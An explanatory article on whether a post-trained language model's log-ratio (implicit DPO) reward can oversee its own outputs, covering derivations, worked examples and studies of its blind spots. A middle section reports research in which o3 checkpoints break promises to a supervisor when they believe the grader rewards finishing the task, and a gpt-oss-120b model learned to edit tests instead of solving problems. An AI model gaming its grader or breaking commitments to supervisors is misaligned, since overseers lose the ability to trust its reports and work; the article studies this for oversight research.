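# Can a Language Model's Own Likelihood Ratios Oversee Its Outputs?

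## How a likelihood ratio becomes a reward

Developers train large language models in stages. In the first and longest, the model learns to predict text. In the later stages, called post-training, developers adjust the same weights until the model gives answers that people prefer or that pass an automatic check. The developer then has two models, one from before post-training and one from after, and each assigns a probability to any answer. The logarithm of the ratio of the later probability to the earlier one, multiplied by a constant, has the mathematical form of a reward, which is a score that training could have been maximising. Papers call this score the implicit reward, though log-ratio reward is a plainer name.

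A log-ratio reward needs only two models that already exist, whereas human judges are slow and a separate scoring model needs its own training run. If the log-ratio is a good score, every post-trained model comes with a built-in overseer. But the overseer and the model it oversees share weights and may well share errors, so a bad score may be hard to notice.

### Policies, references and preference pairs

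In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. For a language model, the action is an answer y to a prompt x, and the policy π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives that answer. The reference policy, π_ref, is the model it is compared with, usually the checkpoint from which training began.

The training signal often comes from preference pairs. A labeller reads a prompt and two answers and marks the better answer. People find this much easier than giving scores on a consistent scale (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, 2026). In most of the popular datasets for methods of this kind, the labeller is now a strong language model, according to Lambert's textbook on post-training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

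To turn such choices into numbers, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians introduced in 1952 for paired comparisons of any sort. It supposes that each answer has a hidden score r(x,y), and that the chance of a labeller preferring one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

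Two answers with equal scores have an even chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Adding the same constant to both scores leaves these probabilities unchanged, so preference data cannot determine the absolute level of a score. An explicit reward model is a network that developers fit to this formula, typically a language model with a small extra output layer that produces one number per answer. Training adjusts the network to make the observed choices as probable as possible.

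Real preferences violate the assumption of a hidden score. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points to cycles, where one answer beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first because a different quality decides each comparison. Labellers also disagree, and the kinds of labeller who produced the data cannot be identified from pairwise choices alone. Pukdee and colleagues proved that, even in these cases, fitting returns the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true preference probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs in the data. They also found that a likelihood ratio is exactly the right score when the preferred answers come from one source and the rejected answers come independently from another. The Bradley–Terry score is then the log of the ratio between an answer's probability under the first source and its probability under the second.

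### From a reward to a policy, and back

Suppose a developer already has a reward r(x,y) and wants a policy that earns a lot of it. Maximising the reward outright is risky. A learned reward is accurate only near the answers it was fitted on, and a policy that is free to move anywhere may end up on answers where the reward is wrong, or collapse onto one high-scoring answer. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for leaving the reference policy, and maximise

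E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here E is the average over answers sampled from π, and β is a positive number that sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving π away from π_ref. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), also over answers sampled from π. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise.

This objective has an exact solution, a result older than language models, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive in a few lines. Both terms are averages over the same answers, so they merge into E[r − β log(π/π_ref)]. Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of E[log(π/π_ref) − r/β]. Since r/β equals log exp(r/β), the two parts combine into a single logarithm, that of π divided by π_ref · exp(r/β). The divisor is almost a probability distribution over answers, except that it need not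 add up to one. Its sum over all possible answers is

Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

and dividing by that sum gives a proper distribution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimise is now KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). The second term does not depend on the policy π, and the first reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimal policy.

The best policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β), which grows exponentially with the reward r, and rescales the results to sum to one. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) interprets this as a generalised Bayesian update, with the reference policy as the prior and exp(r/β) in place of the evidence. The form is the same whether the reward comes from human preferences or from a program that checks answers. The reward dominates when β is small, and the policy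 stays closer to the reference as β increases.

Taking logarithms and rearranging runs the formula backwards:

r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The first term is the log-ratio reward. The second can't be computed in practice, because Z(x) is a sum over every answer the model could write. But Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so β log Z(x) cancels when we subtract the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. The difference between their log-ratio rewards therefore equals the difference between their true rewards. The term doesn't cancel for answers to different prompts, so their log-ratio rewards are not comparable.

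### Direct preference optimization

The Bradley–Terry model uses only gaps between rewards, and the ratio supplies gaps. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues built on this match, puts the log-ratio reward into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the policy on preference pairs directly. For a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the loss is

−log σ( β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

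The older procedure fits an explicit reward model first and then runs reinforcement learning against it. DPO replaces both steps with one supervised loss. Each training step raises the log-probability of the preferred answer (y_w) and lowers that of the rejected one (y_l), with a weight of σ(reward of y_l − reward of y_w), so pairs that the current scores put in the wrong order get larger corrections. Because the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, the preferred answer's probability can fall during training as long as the rejected answer's falls further, and Lambert says this is what usually happens.

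Restricting rewards to this form loses no generality in principle. Any reward that fits the Bradley–Terry model can be converted into a log-ratio reward, with Z(x) equal to 1, by adding an amount that depends only on the prompt. DPO also worked in the original experiments, which used models of up to 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning did slightly better in later controlled comparisons, but that developers of leading models still widely use DPO and related methods because they are simple.

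### Three answers

In this example, a prompt has three possible answers and β is 1. Answer A is correct, B is plausible but wrong, and C is poor.

| Answer | Reference policy | Policy | Ratio | Log-ratio reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 |
| B (plausible, wrong) | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.33 | +0.29 |
| C (poor) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.50 | −0.69 |

The policy still gives the correct answer, A, more often than any other, but the log-ratio reward ranks B first because training raised B's probability and left A's unchanged. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the rewards imply a 57% chance that a labeller would prefer B to A. The reward ranks C correctly. If a labeller now marked A better than B, DPO would weight that correction by 0.57, slightly more than the 0.5 that every pair gets at the start of training, when the policy and reference are identical.

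If a policy starting from the same reference had actually maximised a reward of 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others, the formula would give it probabilities of 0.73, 0.16 and 0.11. Its log-ratio rewards would be +0.38, −0.62 and −0.62, and adding back log Z, which is 0.62 here, would recover the original 1, 0 and 0. So the inversion works, and the problem in the table comes from what the policy learned.

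*Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi et al., 2026) points out that any fixed policy is optimal for its own log-ratio reward. This is true of the policy in the table, where multiplying the reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 by the three ratios gives the policy's probabilities, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. It would also be true of a policy produced by a bug in the training code. To interpret the ratio as the reward the developers intended, one needs to know that training used that reward, penalised KL divergence from that reference, and reached the optimum.

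The derivation assumes that the policy can represent any distribution over answers, and so can reach the optimum. A real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers, so changing the probability of one answer also changes others. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, construct a small case with three answers whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. Their policy has a single parameter, which can raise the first answer's probability only by lowering the second's, and the data consist mostly of comparisons between the first and third answers. The first has the higher reward of those two, so DPO raises its probability and thereby lowers that of the second, the best of the three. The trained policy favors the first answer and gets a lower average reward than the reference policy, even with unlimited data and no labeling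 errors. A single parameter is an extreme restriction, and the case proves that such reversals can happen without showing how common they are in large models.

The penalty is often missing too. According to Lambert, many developers of reasoning models removed it as their training runs grew longer. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that the ratio keeps its meaning without the penalty, because the usual algorithms clip each update and so keep the policy close to the reference. The proof assumes that the policy's ratio to the reference stays within a narrow band. But clipping in PPO and its descendants only limits how far each update moves the policy from its most recent version, so thousands of updates can still take it far from the reference.

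### Token by token

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of the answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The log-ratio reward therefore splits into a sum, with one term per token. Whether the separate terms mean anything is a further question, and Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, answer it by treating writing as a chain of decisions. The state s is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action a is the next token, and the new state s′ is the old text with that token on the end. Let V*(s) be the value of a state: the most reward, net of the KL penalty, that a policy can still expect from there. For an optimal policy,

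β log[π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] = r(s,a) + V*(s′) − V*(s)

The right-hand side is the reward for this token plus the change in value that the token brings. In reinforcement learning, this sum is the advantage of the action. In ordinary preference training, the reward arrives only when the answer is complete, so the term for every earlier token is just the change in value. When these terms are added up over a whole answer, the values of the intermediate states cancel, leaving the total reward minus the value of the bare prompt. That value equals β log Z(x), so it cancels when answers to the same prompt are compared.

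The three answers show how the score adds up across words. Suppose A and B differ only in their last word, while C begins differently. The opening that A and B share has probability 0.8 under the reference and 0.9 under the policy, which adds 0.12 to both scores. After that opening, A's last word has probability 62.5% under the reference and 55.6% under the policy, which subtracts 0.12. For B's last word, the probabilities are 37.5% and 44.4%, which adds 0.17. The totals are still 0 for A and +0.29 for B, but the split locates the error at A's last word, which makes the answer correct but lowers its score.

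Rafailov and colleagues got a more encouraging result from a 2.8-billion-parameter model that they trained with DPO on preferences between whole summaries. They took a correct summary of a post about a job interview and introduced two errors, changing an offer of $38,000 to $250,000 and an entry-level position to a management position. The altered words stood out in the token scores, which hardly changed elsewhere, although no labeller had marked individual words. This is a hand-picked example with no error rate, and they call it an early, qualitative sign.

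The token-level equation also assumes that nothing happens except the model generating text. Once a model calls tools or waits for a user's reply, the next state depends partly on chance. Oh and colleagues show that the log-ratio then still equals the advantage of each action, but the sum of the log-ratios no longer gives the total reward up to a constant. The sum leaves out the effect of luck because the ratio scores only the agent's choices. For example, an agent whose search happens to return the right page gets more reward than its choices alone would explain. The ratio is therefore more useful for finding the bad step in a long task than for judging whether the task succeeded.

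### What an overseer has to do

How good a score must be depends on its use. The least demanding use is ranking, in which the model writes several answers to one prompt and the overseer picks one. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, calls this generate-then-rank, but it is more commonly called best-of-N. *RewardBench 2* (2025) describes how developers also use ranking to build training data. They sample many answers, rank them with a reward model and keep the best for further training. Ranking needs only the order of the scores within a prompt, so the unknown Z(x) doesn't affect it. How far the ranking can be trusted depends on how often the top-scoring answer is the best one. In the example, the log-ratio reward selects B whenever it is among the candidates, even though B is not the best answer.

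To flag a bad answer when there is only one to look at, the overseer needs a threshold, and therefore a score whose level means the same thing from one prompt to the next. Zero is a poor threshold. Averaged over answers sampled from the reference policy, the log-ratio reward equals −β · KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is negative whenever the two models differ; in the example the average is −0.05. An acceptable answer from the reference policy can therefore score below zero, while B, which is wrong, passes. Even if the score's level were stable across prompts, the threshold would need tuning for each use. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns against one fixed threshold for all categories of unsafe content, because the categories differ in how common they are and in how much harm a miss does.

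An overseer can also steer the model by scoring unfinished text, then pushing the model towards the more promising continuation or abandoning a poor start early. For this to work, a fragment's score must predict the quality of the finished answer. The token-level reading, if it holds, is useful here because an advantage is defined in terms of expected future reward. A scorer that ranks complete answers well but is erratic on partial ones is no good for steering.

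Supplying training labels is the hardest of the four. A ranking error spoils only one output, but a labelling error changes the weights and so affects answers to prompts that the overseer never scored. The policy also shifts towards whatever scores well, so the score has to stay accurate on answers that the policy does not yet produce. Accuracy alone is not enough. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a scorer which ranks every answer correctly is always optimal for best-of-N, yet can do worse than a less accurate scorer as the reward in reinforcement learning. This fits with several findings, cited by Pukdee and colleagues, that rewards with a wide spread train policies better, since a scorer that rates good answers only slightly above bad ones gives training very little signal. When the labels come from the policy's own probabilities, they can also reinforce its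 errors, since a policy that already leans towards B will label B as the better answer, and training on that label makes it lean further.

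## What the score inherits from the policy and its training

A short identity shows how far a policy favours its own answers. The log-ratio reward is β times the logarithm that the KL divergence averages over the policy's answers, so over those same answers

E[log-ratio reward] = β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≥ 0

The policy's own answers therefore get an average score of zero or more, however bad they are. In the three-answer example, the average is +0.046 on the policy's samples and −0.052 on the reference policy's. The trained model scores higher on average than the reference model, and the same would be true after any other training that changed the model.

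Suppose a bug produced a policy that gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. This policy gives the poor answer half the time, yet its average score for its own answers is +0.27, six times higher than before. The average measures how far the policy has moved from the reference, regardless of direction.

Single answers can score below zero, as C does in the original example, but a policy rarely writes answers that score far below it. Together, the answers whose probability fell to 5% or less of its former value have a total probability of at most 5% under the policy, because their total under the reference policy is at most 1. An alarm set at that level (a score of about −3β) will therefore go off on at most 5% of the policy's output, whether the output is excellent or terrible. Ranking is affected less, because the identity fixes the average of the scores but not their order.

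### No common pass mark

A positive average would matter less if a fixed score marked an acceptable answer. Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced DPO, call two rewards equivalent when they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Equivalent rewards produce the same preference probabilities and the same optimal policy, so one cannot distinguish them using the preference data or the finished policy.

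Suppose one prompt has two possible answers with true rewards of 10 and 9, and another has two with true rewards of 1 and 0. The reference policy splits its probability evenly between the two answers to each prompt, and β is 1. For both prompts, the optimal policy then gives the better answer 73% of the time, and the log-ratio rewards are +0.38 and −0.62. A pass mark of 5 on the true reward would accept both answers to the first prompt and reject both answers to the second, but no pass mark on the log-ratio reward can do that.

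Sampling more answers does not help to estimate Z(x). Out of each group of equivalent rewards, the log-ratio gives the one for which exp(r/β) averages exactly 1 over the reference policy's answers, whatever the prompt. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) makes the missing term explicit by defining the implicit reward as the log-ratio term plus an offset for each prompt.

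If training reached the optimum, a score above zero means that the answer's reward is higher than a kind of average of the rewards that the reference policy earns on the prompt, with extra weight on the best answers. This average is the missing term β log Z(x). If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, correct answers score above zero and wrong ones below. But the margin depends on how often the reference policy answers the prompt correctly. With β at 1, a correct answer scores +0.84 if the reference policy is right 10% of the time, and only +0.07 if it is right 90% of the time. A small training error could push the second score below zero.

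The score's sign also depends on how developers prepared the reference policy. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues found that the scores of human-preferred answers fell during DPO training when the reference policy had first been trained to imitate those answers. When they skipped that step, the scores stayed above zero. Imitation makes the reference policy's samples resemble the preferred answers, and the average score on those samples has to fall as the trained policy moves away from the reference.

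### Three sources of error

Comparing two answers to the same prompt removes the problem of scale, but the comparison can still be wrong. Let r be the reward the developers intended and r′ the reward that the training signal actually paid. Let s′ be the log-ratio reward that the policy would have if training ran to its end and the comparison used the true starting checkpoint, and let s be the score that someone computes. For the difference between two answers,

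s − r = (r′ − r) + (s′ − r′) + (s − s′)

The first bracket contains faults in the training signal. If labellers prefer a confident tone, or a test suite misses a bug, even perfect training reproduces the mistake, and so does the score.

The second group of faults lies in what the policy learned. Even if the training signal is right on every example, the network may learn something else from it, such as a preference for certain wording. The model that developers start from also matters. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained explicit reward models from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, using the same preference data and settings. They then scored single words as answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama versions scored words about achievement and freedom relatively higher, while the Gemma versions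 favored words about love and friendship. Using a separate scoring model therefore doesn't rule out this kind of error.

The third bracket covers unfinished training and the wrong reference. For unfinished training, *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* shows that a policy π that misses the optimum π* falls short of the best achievable reward, net of the KL penalty, by exactly β · KL(π ‖ π*). In the three-answer example, if the intended reward is 1 for A and 0 for the others, the best achievable value is 0.62. The policy reaches 0.45, less than the 0.50 that the reference policy gets without training.

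The shortfall of 0.17 is also the average amount by which the log-ratio reward is too high on the policy's own answers. An optimal policy would score an answer at β log(π*/π_ref), so the error on that answer is β log(π/π*). Averaging this error over the policy's samples gives the same KL divergence, so the average error grows with the policy's shortfall. The score is 0.91 too high for answer B and 0.38 too low for answer A.

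Using the wrong reference adds a different error. If the policy started from one checkpoint and the score divides by another, each answer's score includes an extra term for how the two checkpoints differ. Christian and colleagues point out that any two models define an implicit reward this way, even if neither was trained from the other. With a small Gemma model as the reference and a small Llama model as the policy, they ranked some 85,500 tokens as one-word answers to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever. "Freedom" came first and "Love" second to last. They weighted the log-ratio by the two models' average probability, because the unweighted version gave extreme scores to junk tokens that neither model would write. The ranking reflects a real difference between the models, but no training run connects them, so there was no training reward for the score to recover.

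### A record of what training changed

Even with the right reference, the ratio only compares the model before and after training. A flaw gets a good score if training rewarded it and a score near zero if training left it unchanged. Both cases are blind spots, meaning errors that a scorer rewards or doesn't penalize. Suppose the reference policy repeats a medical myth in 60% of its answers to a question, and training doesn't change that. The myth and the correct answer then both score about zero, and small accidental shifts in probability decide which ranks higher.

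Training can reward flaws such as a habit of pleasing the grader, the automatic process that scores a model's outputs. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. During training, such a model can look just like one that does what its developers want, because the grader usually rewards that.

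To tell the two apart, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing tasks by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. They then gave both copies a coding task in which the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool but needs that tool to finish.

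The researchers applied this method to checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. The promise-breaking rates in the table below come from the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). The last two columns are calculated from those rates, with the early checkpoint as the reference policy, the late one as the policy, each behaviour as a single answer, and β set to 1.

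| What the grader rewards, according to the documents | Early checkpoint breaks its promise | Late checkpoint breaks its promise | Log-ratio reward for breaking it | Log-ratio reward for keeping it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | 40% | 87% | +0.78 | −1.53 |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% | −0.98 | +0.18 |

The task is the same in both rows, but the score favours whichever behaviour the model has learned to associate with the grader. An overseer built from this ratio would catch broken promises only if the policy predicted that the grader would penalise them. The problem comes mainly from what the policy learned, since a policy can learn to follow the grader even if the grader never rewards a broken promise.

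These numbers are for the retrained copies. The documents lowered promise-breaking at the early checkpoint regardless of their direction, probably because they made honesty more prominent, so the ratio between the original checkpoints could be different. Other tests also support the finding that the grader's influence grows. Højmark and colleagues repeated the measurement on 14 coding evaluations with harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the models more often followed the grader when it conflicted with users, developers or an invented European law, while their choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed little. A second honesty test, about falsifying reports, showed the same pattern as the promise-breaking test.

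The evidence on o3 comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. A separate check used an open OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until it learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problems. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 percentage points in the original model to 86 after this training. With another model, Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15.

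### When DPO matches reward-based training

For a policy trained with DPO, there is a further question of whether the score matches the reward that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older procedure with an explicit reward model, would have pursued. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the two methods are equivalent only under a condition on the reference policy. For a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the optimal policy satisfies

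log[π*(y_w)/π*(y_l)] = log[π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)] + [r(y_w) − r(y_l)]/β

The left side is positive, meaning the optimal policy gives the preferred answer more often, only if the reference policy does not favor the other answer too strongly. Yang and colleagues require this for every pair in the data. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reference policy and β at 0.1, they found that 45.5% of pairs failed this requirement. The reward term averaged 0.20, while the reference term had a standard deviation of about 47. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over all its tokens, so a difference in length alone can easily outweigh the reward.

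The condition correctly identifies when the optimal policy favours the preferred answer, but not when DPO and RLHF diverge. If many labellers judge each pair and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the DPO loss is lowest when the gap in log-ratio rewards equals the gap in true rewards, which is also the RLHF optimum. This holds whichever answer the reference policy prefers. If each pair has only one label, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows without limit, so DPO overshoots the RLHF optimum whether or not the condition holds. Yang and colleagues use only this overshoot to prove divergence, and they accept in their appendix that the algebra behind DPO works in either case. The equivalence of DPO and RLHF depends on labels that show how often each answer wins, a network that can represent the optimum, and training that reaches it.

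Their distinction between relative and absolute preference is still useful. Suppose training raises a good answer's probability from 0.1 to 0.2 and lowers a bad one's from 0.6 to 0.5. With β = 1, the good answer scores +0.69 and the bad one −0.18, which is the right order, although the policy still gives the bad answer two and a half times as often. The policy would therefore answer questions poorly, but an overseer using these scores could pick the better answer whenever it appeared among several samples.

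*Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) makes a more basic case against relying on an implicit reward. It considers a reference policy that is ideal on some prompts and poor on others. It proves, under mild assumptions, that if DPO or any of a broad family of related losses brings the policy closer to the ideal on the poor prompts, it must also move the policy away from the ideal on the good ones. These losses depend on the policy only through its ratio to the reference policy. When the two policies agree, the ratio is 1 for every answer, however good the policies are, and moving away from that point nearly always lowers the loss.

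Suppose people prefer one answer to another 80% of the time, and the reference policy already gives the two answers in that proportion. With β at 1, the DPO optimum multiplies the odds of 4 to 1 by another 4, so the policy gives the favourite 94% of the time. This shift is harmful if the policy should mirror the spread of human preferences, as Hu and colleagues have in mind, but helpful if it should give the favourite as often as possible. With either goal, if the policy stays at 80%, both answers score zero and the score doesn't show which one people prefer. The score can reflect the preference only if training moves the policy away from a distribution that may already have been right.

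### What the reference policy adds

Defenders of the log-ratio reward can reply that it contains information the policy's probability lacks. The policy's probability for an answer reflects length, common phrases and everything else that made the answer likely before training. Dividing by the reference policy's probability removes much of this. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, states as a proposition that DPO increases the odds of the preferred answer relative to the odds under the reference policy. The ratio therefore isolates the effect of the preference labels.

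Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, tested how much this correction helps. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, one Mistral and one Tulu 2, on preference pairs that GPT-4 had scored. They then measured ranking accuracy on validation pairs from the same dataset. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which a scorer gives the better answer the higher score.

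| β in training | Mistral, log-ratio reward | Mistral, raw probability | Tulu 2, log-ratio reward | Tulu 2, raw probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 71.8% | 49.5% | 77.3% | 46.2% |
| 0.01 | 75.1% | 60.5% | 75.8% | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 76.6% | 70.4% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

At the common setting of β = 0.1, the policy's raw probability did no better than chance, while the ratio was right in more than 70% of pairs. The reference policies' own probabilities were right in only about 44%, so dividing by them removed a misleading signal. The ratio's advantage over the raw probability shrank to 6 or 7 percentage points at the smallest β, where the policy could move far enough from the reference for its own probabilities to reflect the labels.

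This answers the objection that the ratio only measures the policy's confidence, but not the objection that the ratio repeats the errors of its training. GPT-4 scored both the training pairs and the validation pairs, so a mistake that GPT-4 makes consistently would count as a success in this test. The correction can also do harm where the reference policy was right and training made things worse, as with answers A and B in the three-answer example.

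Liu and colleagues found that using a stronger model as the reference in DPO training improved results only if it was similar to the model being trained, for instance in its architecture or pretraining data.

A policy could also rank pairs accurately and still write poor answers. The Mistral model ranked pairs best at a β of 0.005, but its answers won only 12.4% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction-following, compared with 16.3% at a β of 0.01. At 0.005, the Tulu 2 model's output degenerated, but its log-ratio reward still ranked 75% of the validation pairs correctly.

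## Why the ratio is sensitive to wording

Liu and colleagues tested the log-ratio reward on pairs from the same dataset they had used for training. In use, an overseer must also score good answers phrased in words that training never rewarded, and the ratio handles these badly. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared the log-ratio reward with explicit reward models built from the same language models and trained on the same preference pairs with the same Bradley–Terry loss. The two differed only in how they turned an answer into a number. The log-ratio reward depended more on the particular tokens in an answer and usually ranked reworded answers less accurately, though it often did as well or better on unfamiliar subjects.

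### One training step, two scores

A language model's main network turns a text into a hidden representation, a list of numbers that tends to reflect what the text means. The output layer turns that list into probabilities for the next token, using a separate row of weights for every token in the vocabulary. An explicit reward model replaces the output layer with a single row of weights and applies it once, to h(x,y), the representation of the whole prompt and answer. The log-ratio reward keeps the output layer and uses it at every token of the answer.

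Razin and colleagues worked out how one gradient step on a preference pair changes the score of some other answer y′ to a prompt x′. To keep the algebra readable, they held the main network fixed and let training change only the last layer. For an explicit reward model, the change is

Δr(x′,y′) = ηg · ⟨h(x′,y′), h(x,y_w) − h(x,y_l)⟩

Here η is the learning rate and g is the weight σ(reward of y_l − reward of y_w), which also appears in DPO. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is large when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The new answer's words affect its score only through its representation. If that representation is closer to the preferred answer's than to the rejected one's, the score rises, even if the new answer shares no words with either.

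The log-ratio reward behaves differently. In a small example, a user asks whether a statement is true, and the policy can answer "yes", "no", "certainly" or "nope". A labeller prefers "yes" to "no". The policy starts out identical to the reference, β is 1, and one gradient step raises the output layer's raw score for "yes" by 0.1 and lowers the score for "no" by 0.1. The last column uses made-up representations in which "certainly" is close to "yes" and "nope" is close to "no".

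| Answer | Probability before the step | Change in log-ratio reward | Change in explicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes (preferred) | 0.4 | +0.08 | +0.09 |
| certainly | 0.3 | −0.02 | +0.08 |
| no (rejected) | 0.2 | −0.12 | −0.09 |
| nope | 0.1 | −0.02 | −0.08 |

The explicit reward model applies what it learned about "yes" and "no" to their synonyms. The log-ratio reward, however, penalizes "certainly" exactly as much as "nope". The training step did not change the output rows for either word, and their probabilities fell only because "yes" gained more probability than "no" lost.

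In longer answers, every token a of the new answer interacts with every token b of the training answer. Each pairing contributes the inner product of two representations, one of the text before a and one of the text before b, multiplied by a coefficient:

ρ(a,b) = [1 if a = b, otherwise 0] − p(a | text before b) − p(b | text before a) + Σ p(v | text before a) · p(v | text before b)

The sum runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary. The change in the score is the total contribution for the preferred answer minus the total for the rejected answer, all multiplied by ηgβ².

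The coefficient ρ is positive when the two tokens match. It can be negative when they differ, most likely when each token would fit well in the other's place, as synonyms do. If the policy splits its probability evenly between "yes" and "certainly" in both places, ρ is +0.5 when the tokens match and −0.5 when they differ. A preferred answer containing "yes" therefore lowers "certainly" in similar contexts as much as it raises "yes". The signs flip for the rejected answer, so penalizing "no" can raise "nope".

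### Words that training never used

Razin and colleagues proved a version of this for answers that never appear in the training data. They assume that the main network stays fixed, that every training answer is a single token, and that both kinds of scorer can rank all the training pairs correctly. They also assume that the reference policy is the starting checkpoint and that the learning rate is small enough for gradient descent to converge.

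Both scorers then reach perfect accuracy on the training pairs. On pairs of unseen one-token answers, the log-ratio reward is exactly 50% accurate at every step of training, however good the representations are. The explicit reward model's accuracy depends on the quality of the representations. After enough training, it correctly ranks at least every unseen pair that is ranked correctly by the max-margin separator, the row of weights that divides preferred from rejected training answers by the widest margin.

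The proof for the log-ratio reward shows that any two tokens missing from the training answers tie, as "certainly" and "nope" do. No gradient reaches their output rows, so the gap between their log-probabilities never changes. Their log-ratio rewards therefore stay equal, and a tie counts as half right.

The theorem depends heavily on its assumptions. When developers train a whole network, each step also changes the representations, which can move the scores of unseen words. Razin and colleagues could not determine in general how these changes affect the scores, because that depends on the architecture, so they relied on experiments to show that the sensitivity to wording persists. They also cite a result by Im and Li, who proved under similar conditions that the log-ratio reward can generalise well to new prompts if the answers are the same as in training. The theorem therefore concerns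 unfamiliar answers and doesn't establish how the score behaves on unfamiliar prompts.

### Agreeing in other words

The first test of rewording used prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement. Razin and colleagues wrote four answers that agree, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four that disagree, such as "My judgement: no", and always marked agreement as better. They trained both kinds of scorer on 80 prompts, starting from four small language models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and this time updating all the weights. Then they tested the scorers on the original answers and on paraphrases.

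The explicit reward models and the log-ratio rewards both ranked the original answers perfectly, including on 40 new prompts. On the paraphrases, the explicit reward models were still right every time, but the log-ratio rewards were right in about 2% of pairs, on old and new prompts alike. If training had had no effect on how the log-ratio reward scored the new words, it would have been right half the time, so training had made it score disagreement higher whenever the wording changed.

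The negative coefficients for synonyms could produce such a reversal, but the choice of phrases probably contributed. Half of the disagreeing answers in training began with "My", and none of the agreeing ones did. Both agreeing paraphrases also began with "My", as in "My response would be certainly", so training had lowered the probability of their first word. The disagreeing paraphrases began with "I lean toward", which no training answer used. The opening word is still a superficial cue of the kind Razin and colleagues describe, and it did not cause the same error in the explicit reward models. But other paraphrases might have given an accuracy well above 2%.

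### Chat, translation, maths and code

A more realistic comparison used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Razin and colleagues trained one set of scorers on 2,000 pairs of general chat answers from UltraFeedback and another on 1,000 pairs of maths solutions from RewardMATH. They had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the UltraFeedback test answers and translate them into French and Spanish. They read 40 of the paraphrases and found that 39 kept the original meaning. The table gives ranking accuracy, averaged over the six models and three training runs for each.

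| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit reward model | Log-ratio reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench maths | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| UltraFeedback | RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
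| UltraFeedback | RewardBench code | 75.4% | 83.0% |
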